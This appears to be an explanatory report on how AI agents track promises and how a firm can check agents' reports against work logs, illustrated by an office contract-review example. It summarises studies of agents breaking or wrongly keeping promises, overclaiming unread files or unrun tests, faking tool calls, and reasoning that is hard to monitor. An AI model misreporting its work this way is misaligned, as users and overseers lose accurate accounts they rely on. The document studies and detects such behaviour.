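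Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged the cancellation, wrote that it would not book the room, and then booked it a few turns later when the agenda was final. Qwen3.8-27B, three times the size, never did this after a direct cancellation from the requester. But it dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs when a colleague of the requester directly told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 per cent. The lower figures in the table also include hints and automated notices, which GPT-6.1 Sol usually checked with the requester. Like greater size, letting the smaller models reason before answering helped them keep track of cancellations but also made them more likely to obey people who had no authority to cancel.

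A paragraph of policy explaining who may cancel a request largely stopped the larger models from obeying people who were not allowed to cancel it. It did little to stop the smaller models from acting on promises they had been released from, and GPT-6 Luna acted on such promises more often with the policy (49 per cent of runs) than without it (21 per cent).

### Recording the creditor is not enough

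Wei and colleagues reminded agents whom each promise was for by adding a note to every turn with the promise, its creditor and anyone the creditor had named to decide. The rate of wrongly dropped promises fell from 64 to 10 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 58 to 19 for GPT-6 Luna. But the rate of acting on a promise after a valid release rose from 53 to 74 per cent for Gemma, from 32 to 47 for Llama and from 21 to 37 for GPT-6 Luna. The note still described the promise as an open commitment after the creditor had cancelled it, and the models acted on the note.

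Adding a line with the promise's current status, including who had released it, reduced the error to 32 per cent for Gemma and 3 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, though Llama did not improve. The researchers' own software supplied this line from the script, which no real operator could do. They therefore gave five of the models tools to keep a ledger themselves, recording each promise, its creditor and every change of status, and showed the model its ledger after each new message. (They left out GPT-6.1 Sol, which had never acted on a released promise.)

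With the ledger, four of the five models almost stopped acting on released promises. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 67 to 6 per cent. But nobody had told the models who could release a promise, so they also recorded a valid release when the person cancelling had no authority to do so, in 42 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Luna and up to 85 per cent for Llama. They then acted on those entries. The ledger preserved remarks like Ben's, which an agent might otherwise have forgotten by Wednesday. After subtracting the baseline, the rate at which Gemma wrongly dropped promises rose from 11 to 55 per cent.

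GPT-6 Luna did much better with the ledger and policy together. It handled 29 per cent of episodes correctly with neither, 43 per cent with the ledger alone, 49 per cent with the policy alone and 83 per cent with both, and it recorded no false releases. The other four models also did better with both than with the policy alone, but only by 4 to 10 percentage points, and the margins of error overlap. Llama still recorded false releases in 68 per cent of runs. The case for combining the two therefore rests mainly on one model's results and the sensible explanation that the policy specifies which changes to record and the ledger keeps them from being lost.

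An operator can go further and take the decision away from the model. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a group of agents for mathematical research in which only the coordinating agent can write to the task ledger, and only under fixed conditions. An office harness could let the agent propose marking a promise "released" but accept the change only if the message came from the login of the creditor or a named delegate. That would stop every false release based on a direct message from Ben, whichever model the firm used. A model would still have to judge whether Alice's "looks like we won't need a schedule" was a release. Wei and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

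### Ben tries to cancel the schedule

Here is how the ledger might record the promise to Alice. Under the firm's policy, only the person who made a request, or someone they have named, may cancel it.

| Time | Event | Ledger entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:05 | The agent promises Alice the schedule | **Open.** Owed to Alice; condition: all 40 contracts reviewed; to be sent within one working day of that. Source: message 31 |
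| Tuesday, 14:20 | Ben writes, "Don't bother with the payment schedule" | **Open.** Ben tried to cancel (message 58); he is neither the creditor nor a delegate |
| Tuesday, 14:21 | The agent asks Alice whether she still wants it | **Open.** Question sent to Alice (message 59) |
| Tuesday, 15:10 | Alice replies that she does | **Open.** Confirmed by Alice (message 61) |
| Wednesday, 16:00 | The harness logs the last contract review | **Due** by Thursday, 16:00. Source: log entries for 40 contracts |
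| Thursday, 11:30 | The agent reports that it has sent the schedule | **Due.** Report received, not yet checked |
| Thursday, 11:32 | Software finds the message and attachment in the mail server's records | **Kept.** Source: mail server record |

If Alice had replied that Ben was right, the entry would read "released by Alice", with her message as the evidence. Ben's message alone would never be enough to record a release, even if it turned out to be accurate.

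If Alice doesn't reply before Thursday afternoon, the agent should send the schedule, because its promise still holds and an unwanted schedule does little harm. For a payment or a deletion, where a mistake could be hard to undo, the agent should wait and record that it is waiting, even if that makes it late.

### Acting when the moment comes

In the example, the harness detected that the review was complete. Agents are less dependable when they have to notice such things themselves. Doing so takes what psychologists call prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at the right time while busy with something else.

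*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it with a simulated week of 80 steps and 81 tasks, such as taking medicine at nine or booking an appointment when a slot opens. At each step the agent had to choose an everyday activity and decide whether any task was due. Some cues appeared only if the agent checked a clock, an inbox or another source. Missed tasks and mistimed actions both lower the score, which is twice the number of correct actions divided by the sum of that figure, the number of wrong actions and the number of missed tasks. An agent that did eight of ten due tasks and took four wrong actions would score 16/22, or 73 per cent.

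Eight models were tested in eight setups. In the best setup, where the agent could switch on a periodic prompt to check its sources, the models averaged 65.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1. (The abstract gives 65.1 as GPT-5.4's score, but the detailed results show that it is the average.) Forcing a prompt every 30 simulated minutes raised the number of wrong actions across the eight models to 489, from 199 without prompts.

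Liu and Gabriel also had agents keep a to-do list. The list reduced wrong actions to 134, but the agents completed only 21 of the 56 tasks they had learned about on an earlier day, compared with 25 without the list. That difference is too small to show that lists do harm, but they clearly did not solve the problem. No setup completed more than 50 per cent of these tasks, or of tasks that somebody had changed or rescheduled. The best setup caught only about one in six cues that came from a source other than the clock.

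*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder task, in which nobody has asked for a reminder. If a user mentions putting a cello in a taxi's boot and later writes, "I've arrived," the model should mention the cello. In some versions the user has already dealt with the problem, and the model should say nothing about it. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.2 spoke up in 98 per cent of the cases that needed it but handled only 44 per cent of the resolved ones correctly, a weakness that a test without resolved cases would have missed. GPT-4o was better at keeping quiet (83 per cent) but worse at speaking up (63 per cent).

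The models often remembered the fact but failed to mention it. After 100,000 tokens of conversation, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98 per cent of the time when asked where the cello was, but it raised the matter unprompted in under 40 per cent of cases. On tasks like the cello, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 57 to 100 per cent when the user had explicitly asked for a warning, although it fell to 60 per cent when the user's last message also contained an unrelated request. A promise is usually explicit, so the higher figures are more relevant to Alice.

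Both studies used models that are now several versions old. In the workplace episodes, where an automated message announced that the condition held, GPT-6.1 Sol kept every promise that nobody had cancelled, apart from the announcements with no text. This suggests that, as a simple precaution, the harness should detect the condition where ordinary software can do so, mark the promise as due and tell the agent. It should also check that the agent still has permission to act. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), hardly any benchmarks test whether agents notice this themselves.

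### Promises that the agent could have kept

An agent may break a promise because it has forgotten it or because another action brings a larger reward. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games where each player announces a move and then privately chooses one. In one game, three players each have five tokens and decide how many to put in a common pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each player gets back only half of every token they contribute. A player who announces five and contributes none ends up with 2.5 more tokens than by keeping the promise, while the group as a whole ends up with 2.5 fewer.

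On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, from 29 per cent for a small Qwen model to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. They took a profitable deviation 73 per cent of the time when it would not hurt the group, and 38 per cent of the time when it would. Most of their explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, but the prompt had asked for only brief reasoning.

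This is weak evidence about promises to people like Alice. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves and told each model that it had made one. They also told the models to maximise their payout in games played once, with no penalty for deviating. A model that follows those instructions will often have to ignore the announcement. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break an assigned promise would probably break their own as well, but they did not test this. The result is more worrying when a firm tells an agent to get the lowest price from suppliers, because those instructions resemble the ones in the games.

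*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined promises that agents made themselves while running simulated businesses. For 525 promises to send money or goods, the simulator's records showed whether the agent kept them. Agents kept 31.5 per cent of those in emails that the study classed as neutral and 56.9 per cent of those in emails it classed as misaligned, so an innocent-looking message did not indicate a reliable promise. However, the misaligned emails contained only 58 of the promises, and the comparison covers just four senders. Some of the promises may also have been offers that the other side never accepted. A ledger with a field for a promise's conditions would have recorded those as expired.

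### Whether the text can reveal a broken promise

Some promises are about how the agent will work. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave six models 50 files to check one at a time, along with a tool that could process them all at once. In all ten of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read each file individually but then used the batch tool. No model followed the procedure in any of the 60 runs.

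That 0 per cent comes from the condition in which the request said only "check these files". When the request expressly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied in 90 to 100 per cent of runs, while GPT-4o never did and Llama 3.3 did in 10 per cent. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance to 75 per cent, and a single correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 runs where Shin tried it. The breach is therefore far from inevitable, though each percentage for a single model rests on about ten runs. Compliance also depended on the task. When told to, the models recorded a reason for each decision 97 per cent of the time but masked personal data before analysing it only 4 per cent of the time.

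Shin also argues that nobody can detect such a breach from the agent's text alone, however good the reader, and bases this on the data processing inequality. If *B* is what the agent did, *Y* is its text and *f*(*Y*) is any judgement based on the text, then

I(*B*; *f*(*Y*)) ≤ I(*B*; *Y*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A reader cannot extract more information about the agent's conduct than its text contains. That is correct, but the text may contain some. If honest and dishonest runs produced exactly the same reports, the right-hand side would be zero and nobody could tell them apart. An agent that skimmed 50 files in one batch may instead misquote one of them or miss an error that a careful reader would have found. The theorem rules out recovering everything from the text, which is a much weaker conclusion than Shin draws.

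Shin's own results point the same way. Nine non-experts who read only the text barely agreed with one another, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. But language models judging the same text were right 40 to 53 per cent of the time on average, and 60 per cent at best, when guessing among the three possible answers would give 33. The test had only 29 items, so the best score means about 17 right answers, compared with about ten from guessing. This is some sign that the text contains information that helps in judging the sessions, but the sample is very small.

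Even the best of these judges was wrong two times in five, while scoring the tool calls directly was at least 95 per cent accurate. So when the agent promises Alice that it will open each contract separately, the ledger entry should name 40 separate file reads in the work log as the evidence for whether it kept the promise.

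## Checking the agent's account of its work against the log

When the office agent finishes the contract review, it reports to Alice that it has reviewed all 40 contracts, that it has made no payments, and that the totals in the schedule add up. Somebody has to compare this report with the work log to find out which of these statements she can rely on.

### From a report to a list of claims

The checker splits the report into claims, decides what kind each one is, and looks for a log entry that supports it. A claim without one is unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the claims in coding agents' reports into actions (63 per cent), outcomes (32 per cent) and things the agent said it had not done (5 per cent).

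To verify a claim that the agent acted on an object, the checker needs a log entry for that action on that object. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's software finds the first log entry whose target contains the file name or command in the claim. A stricter checker would also compare the type of action, since an entry for reading a file does not support a claim to have edited it.

When the agent reports leaving something out or alone, its claim passes the check if no log entry involves that thing. This check relies on the log being complete, so the checker should also look at the bank's records.

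The log can support a claim about an outcome, such as that the totals add up, only if the agent did something that tested the claim and the harness logged the result.

| Claim in the report | Kind | What the checker looks for | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all 40 contracts" | Action | A read of each of the 40 files | Entries for 31; nothing for the other nine |
| "I emailed you the schedule" | Action | The call to the mail tool and the mail server's record | Supported |
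| "I made no payments" | Omission | No payment in the log or in the bank's records | Supported |
| "Contract 17 needs 90 days' notice" | Outcome | The clause, in the logged text of the contract | Supported |
| "The totals add up" | Outcome | A calculation on the final schedule, with its result | Unsupported; the agent edited the schedule after its last calculation |

An unsupported claim may still be true. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) separate claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond the records, and leave a claim unresolved if the evidence for it is missing. Alice's totals may be right, but she has no reason yet to think so, and recalculating them would take her a minute.

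### What "all tests pass" requires

Programmers often receive a report that all tests pass, meaning that small programs have run the new code and found no fault. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a session that ended with this claim after twelve actions. The agent had only read files and searched the text of the tests, without running them.

To support a claim about tests, the log has to contain the command that ran them and its output, and whoever checks the claim has to read that output in full. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered a code-checking tool's output down to a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and then announced "All clean." The tool can print the same line when it has found errors, and a later check found one.

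The run must also be of the version that the agent's report describes. Another agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check in its log showed an older version of the software. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, found six unsupported reports about newly created software. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

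Finally, the agent's test has to cover everything the agent claims. One agent started a plug-in in isolation, connected to a stand-in for the real service, and assured the user that the plug-in would start normally. It hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have written instead that the plug-in had started with the stand-in, but that nobody had yet tried it with the real service.

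Checkers with little time should concentrate on claims of success. All nine unsupported final reports on building and improving agents in *AgentSWE* claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure.

### "I reviewed all 40 contracts"

The checker should take the list of 40 file names from the task, because the agent's report might omit some. For each name, the checker searches the harness log and the logs of any subagents. An ordinary read, a search or a script counts if it returned text from the contract to the model.

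Suppose this turns up 31 contracts, and the file server's records show no access to the other nine either. The claim is then false.

The 31 contracts need further checking, because the agent could have opened them without reviewing them. The harness may have passed only the first pages of a long contract to the agent, which the checker can find out by comparing the logged text with the file. Someone who knows contracts would have to judge whether the agent understood what it read.

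The right correction is "I opened 31 of the 40 contracts", followed by the names of the other nine. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the part of a claim that the records support. An agent that withdrew its whole report would avoid a false statement, but Alice would lose 31 usable reviews.

Matching claims to the log doesn't catch omissions. If the agent had written "My review covered notice periods, prices and renewal dates", this might be true, but Alice would still assume that it had opened all 40. The checker therefore has to compare the log with the task as well as with the report, and look for requested work that the agent neither did nor mentioned.

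### How often agents claim too much

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested both kinds of misleading report in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Their test, OverclaimBench, has five jobs, each with 100 to 519 files to review: a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release some software, a plan for a software team's coming weeks and a set of mathematical proofs. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs. All the files for a job fitted into the context window of every proprietary model, the tools worked, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

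Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap, so about 80 per cent misled the reader. This rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and a model can compile a file without reading its text.

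A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it reached the model, whether through an ordinary read, a search or a subagent. When every such line had to reach the model, only 19.3 per cent of runs were complete. Among the runs that passed the first, more lenient test, less than half of the lines reached the model in about one in six.

Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each job, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, to find out whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32.4 per cent. Agents reported 83 per cent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2 per cent when they had not, so the misses came from the unread files, and the false claim hid them. Agents that admitted an incomplete review let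 their readers know that somebody still had to finish it, though they missed even more defects, 76.8 per cent, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the errors were hard to spot.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, requiring agents to share the work among subagents reduced misleading reports from 46 to about 31 per cent of all runs. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them with misleading reports rose from 81 to 94 per cent. Alice would be misled less often, but if a review was incomplete, she would be even less likely to learn this from the report.

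Software counted the files, and a language model judged whether the agent had claimed in each report that the missing work was done, hidden the gap or admitted it. The model gave the same verdict all eight times for 91 per cent of the incomplete runs. This shows that its verdicts were usually consistent, but they could still be wrong.

Five jobs are too few to estimate a rate for agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly against Claude Opus, which may have made that family's results worse. A review of 40 contracts is smaller than any of the five jobs. The result gives Alice good reason to check whether the agent opened every file, but she can't take 67.9 per cent as the chance that it left some unopened.

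### Reports from real work

Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from developers' ordinary sessions with coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. They also classified 339 such claims, all from cases where a user had objected and the agent had conceded. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Often it had made real edits and passed real tests, which made its reports believable. One agent reported "Done" after merging some changes and passing 225 tests, but it had sent the result to the wrong place.

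The developers in these sessions had chosen to publish their logs, so their habits may not be typical. Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same public collection and found that reports mention 9.4 per cent of actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because a useful report has to be shorter than the log. But when a model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored only 0.20, where 1 is perfect. Reports left out about as much when the session had gone well as when a developer later had to correct the code.

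They also asked whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six types of action, such as read, write and execute, and calculated

*D* = *C*(report, plan) − *C*(report, log)

where *C* is the share of the report's sequence that appears, in the same order, in the other sequence. Suppose the agent planned to read, write and execute, but in fact read twice and then wrote. If its report implies read, write and execute, all of it matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, so *D* is one-third. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan.

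Across 2,327 sessions the median *D* was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But *D* rose steeply with the share of the plan that the agent had failed to carry out in order (correlation 0.55). Reports followed the log when agents kept to their plans, but shifted towards the plan when agents departed from it.

The measure is coarse, because a report with four claims can produce only a few values. Both sides of the correlation also use the same log, so mistakes in classifying logged actions would raise both. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed the result, but it does not rule out this problem. A checker can still use the result by comparing the report more closely with the log when the log shows that the agent changed course halfway. Leaving the plan was not a bad sign in itself, since developers corrected the code no more often afterwards.

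### Whether a model can do the checking

Simple rules could classify fewer than half of the claims in these reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave most of the rest to a language model and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67 per cent of the claims, while the researchers accepted 36 per cent. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.185.

The model's errors mostly favoured the agent. The hand coding rejected 37 of the 66 claims that the model accepted, more than half, though these were the difficult claims. The model wrongly rejected only seven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35 per cent of claims were unsupported. The 9.4 per cent figure also relies partly on the model's matches, and because the model found too many, the true figure is probably lower.

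Advani (2026) offers an explanation for this leniency in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Advani collected customer-service runs in which an agent reported success although the database showed that the task had failed, then tested whether five models could tell these from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. The models gave credit for confident closing language, which was common in the false reports. A simple program that counted words and pairs of words scored 0.83 on new tasks, although it might fail on an agent with a different writing style.

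The judges in Advani's test included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra. When given the log and simply asked to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 60 per cent of them, and 79 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then used the same model to build a checker called FaithDetector, which goes through the report claim by claim, looking for the kinds of error they had catalogued. It caught 87 per cent, and 91 per cent of its flags were right. The same team supplied the catalogue and the correct answers, so the checker may miss the same errors they did, but the gain from a better procedure is large.

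Model judges do best on narrow questions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), models agreed well with people about whether an agent had read particular files, but poorly when they had to follow every action through a long log. Ordinary software can count files without a model. It makes sense to have software match names, commands and times, have a model suggest relevant log entries for the remaining claims, and have a person check those that would cost money if they were wrong.

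An operator choosing a judge should look at the share of bad claims it catches and the share of its flags that are right, rather than how often it agrees with a human. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with a human in 77 per cent of cases. But the human had passed 90 of the 100 cases, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed in 90 per cent and caught none of the bad claims.

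In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) explain how to check the judge against human labels. People label a sample of cases the judge passed and cases it flagged, without seeing its verdicts. Dubois and colleagues also make the judge cite the lines it relies on, because models sometimes report content that is not there. The whole process must be repeated if the judge's model changes.

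All of this assumes a genuine log, and agents have been known to fake tool calls in their transcripts.

### Evidence graphs

Logs run in chronological order, so someone checking a claim has to search for the records that bear on it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) reorganises the log around the claims. Its software copies the session's records unchanged and links each one to its place in the original transcript. A model then groups related records, such as a command and its output, into units of evidence, and groups those units into phases of work, such as inspecting, executing and validating. It also adds labelled links, which can record that a step used a file, produced a table, was followed by a check, or supports a claim.

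In the contract review, Alice could click on "the totals add up" and follow links to the schedule, the calculation that checked it, and the edit made afterwards. She would not have to read the entries about contracts.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two sessions. In the first, an agent analysed air-quality data, and the graph linked the reported daily pattern back through a chart and a table to the script, including the script's failed first run and its repair. In the second, an agent added a function to a software library, and the graph showed which test had checked the main behaviour and which had checked a later correction. The finished code no longer showed this difference.

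These examples show that the graphs can be built and followed. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the graphs help reviewers find more errors or find them faster. The copied records are reliable, but the groups and links above them are a model's interpretation. A link marked "supports" may be wrong in the same way as a lenient judge's verdict. Kim and colleagues call the graph an aid to auditing and keep the original records one click away. Alice should read those records before she relies on a link.

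### What the agent's stated reasoning adds

The log shows that the agent skipped nine contracts, but not why. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, often called a chain of thought, may explain why. Kirgis and colleagues consider the chain of thought especially important to log because it often reveals an intention before any action does. An agent that considers deceiving its user and then decides against it makes the same tool calls as one that never considered it.

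#### Whether it gives the real cause

Researchers test whether a model accurately reports its reasoning by asking it the same question with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting that the answer is C. If the hint changes the answer, an honest account should mention it. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models disclosed six kinds of hints in well under 20 per cent of cases. They concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

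Not everyone reads such results as evidence of a false account. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may leave out a hint because it has limited room to reason. That would make the agent less suspect, but it would not help Alice much. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires an explanation to disclose every critical cause, so a text that omits one fails, whatever the reason.

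The stated reasoning is better evidence when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies that support this, along with others in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and finds that this depends on the difficulty of the task. Working out 40 payment dates takes many steps, so the written steps probably matter to the result. Alice most wants to know why the agent skipped a contract, but skipping one takes no calculation, so the stated reason is weakest as evidence there.

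In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that the model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and is better at controlling what it writes. This does not mean that it disguises its reasoning, only that it can. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than its earlier models, but still legible and informative. An operator who found one model's reasoning informative therefore cannot assume the same of the next model.

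Reasoning can be useful to a checker even when nobody can trace its causes. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a monitor could tell whether a hint had changed the answer, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In a second experiment, the researchers found relevant signals inside the model, but a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than always guessing the most common verdict.

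#### Hidden and summarised reasoning

The firm may never receive the full text of the agent's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Google's programming interface returns a signed code in place of the text, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the reasoning. Only 11.5 per cent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

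A summary can leave out reasons that the full reasoning included. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the usefulness of summaries and full reasoning for predicting correct answers depended greatly on how strong the reader was and whether the reader could see the original question. The log should therefore state whether it holds the full reasoning or a summary.

Providers withhold the full text of the reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it and because it may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman propose giving the full text to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and auditors, as some developers have already done with the evaluation organisation METR. In a dispute with a supplier, the firm might have to ask its provider to let such an auditor read the reasoning.

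#### Whether to log it

The best argument for logging is that it helps monitors catch misconduct. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have detected the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running. Admissions in an agent's reasoning are particularly valuable. If the agent writes "nine left, but I'll report a full review", Alice learns that it knows the review is incomplete and plans to claim otherwise, which she couldn't learn from a list of opened files.

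However, Bindschaedler and colleagues left reasoning out of their logs because of privacy and other objections. Fluent reasoning could also persuade people who ought to be looking at the actions. And if developers penalise a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. That last objection does not apply to a firm that only stores the text, unless the text later ends up in training data.

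On balance, a firm that receives the agent's reasoning and may lawfully keep it should do so. It should store the reasoning separately, give few people access, and delete it sooner than the work log. The checker can use the reasoning to decide where to look, but should never mark a claim as supported because the reasoning agrees with it, since the agent wrote both.

The agent's stated reason can also help the firm decide what to change in a rerun. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that it stopped after 31 contracts because its context window was nearly full, the firm can rerun the review in two batches of 20 and see whether the agent opens them all.

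## Estimating future reliability from past records

Suppose the firm has checked 300 of the office agent's promises, and the agent kept every one. Alice wants to know how likely the agent is to keep the next one. Even with a perfect record, its true failure rate could be well above zero, especially if failures tend to happen together, some logs are missing or the checker makes mistakes.

### What to count

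A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, and the firm should define both before looking at the results. If the agent skips nine contracts in one of ten reviews, it has failed in 10 per cent of reviews but only about 2 per cent of contracts. Alice pays suppliers from the finished schedule, so she should count reviews.

The firm also has to decide whether a schedule sent an hour late is a failure, and which promises to count. All promises that fell due between January and June would be a clear population, which leaves out promises that expired or that the creditor released.

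*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results that AI developers have reported. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Pooling these results makes no sense because they count different things, and a "0%" published without a total might have been rounded down.

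An agent's failure rate can depend as much on how failure is defined as on the agent. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which agents handle airline customers, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Without the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that agents got right in all five attempts rose, on average, from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The firm should therefore read the failures before blaming the agent. It should also read a sample of the successes just as critically, because removing only failures will always make the agent look better.

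### What a clean record proves

The formula for auditing a sample of memory entries also works for promises, as long as one failure doesn't make another more likely. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the value at which the chance of *n* kept promises in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that applies the formula to robots, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50. For an agent that has kept all of 300 promises, the bound is about 1 per cent. If the agent had broken two of them, the bound would be about 2.1 per cent, although the observed rate would be 0.7 per cent.

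### Promises that fail together

The 300 promises may come from ten contract reviews, with 30 promises in each. If the harness drops one of Alice's messages during a review, several promises from that review may fail for the same reason. So 30 promises from one review provide less information than 30 from separate jobs.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. With groups of size *m*, the effective sample size is

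*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so 300 promises carry as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Correlations can be higher. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered 120 questions 20 times each. The correlation was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

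The adjusted figure is approximate and applies only to the quantity being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes 1,000 rows of data that were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile.

The firm also cannot calculate ρ from a clean record, because without failures there is no variation. It has to take a value from similar work. If it assumed the worst case, in which each review succeeds or fails as a whole, it would have only ten observations and a bound of 26 per cent.

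### Missing logs

Now suppose the mail server's records show 16 more runs that left no log, each with one promise. In the worst case, all 16 promises failed, and the failure rate for the 316 past promises is 5.1 per cent. That is already higher than the upper bound that allowed for correlation. The upper bound for future promises would be between 7 and 8 per cent, even if failures were independent.

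A larger sample would not help if one run in 20 still left no log. The firm would do better to look for other evidence about the 16 unlogged runs. If mail server records show that the agent kept its promise in 12 of them, the worst-case failure rate falls to 4 in 316, or 1.3 per cent.

A crash can stop the log and break the promise at the same time, which is a reason to assume that every missing run failed, even though this may seem harsh. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before analysing their logs, although they say that the right treatment depends on the purpose. If a firm is estimating reliability, removing incomplete runs could delete the failures it wants to count.

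### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

A firm with thousands of an agent's promises to check will probably use software. Suppose the agent made 5,000 promises and broke 100, or 2 per cent. The software catches 92 per cent of broken promises (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90 per cent of kept ones (its specificity), so it flags 92 of the broken promises and 490 of the 4,900 kept ones. Only 92 of the 582 flags, about 16 per cent, are correct, and the raw flag rate of 11.6 per cent is nearly six times the true failure rate.

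If the firm knows the checker's error rates, it can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula gives a true rate of (0.1164 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0164 / 0.82, or 2 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by writing the flag rate as the sum of correct flags and false alarms, then solving for the true rate.

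The firm estimates the error rates from a hand-labelled sample, and when failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the specificity estimate. An estimate of 92 per cent instead of 90 would give a corrected failure rate of 4.3 per cent, while an estimate of 88 would give a rate below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate rested on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

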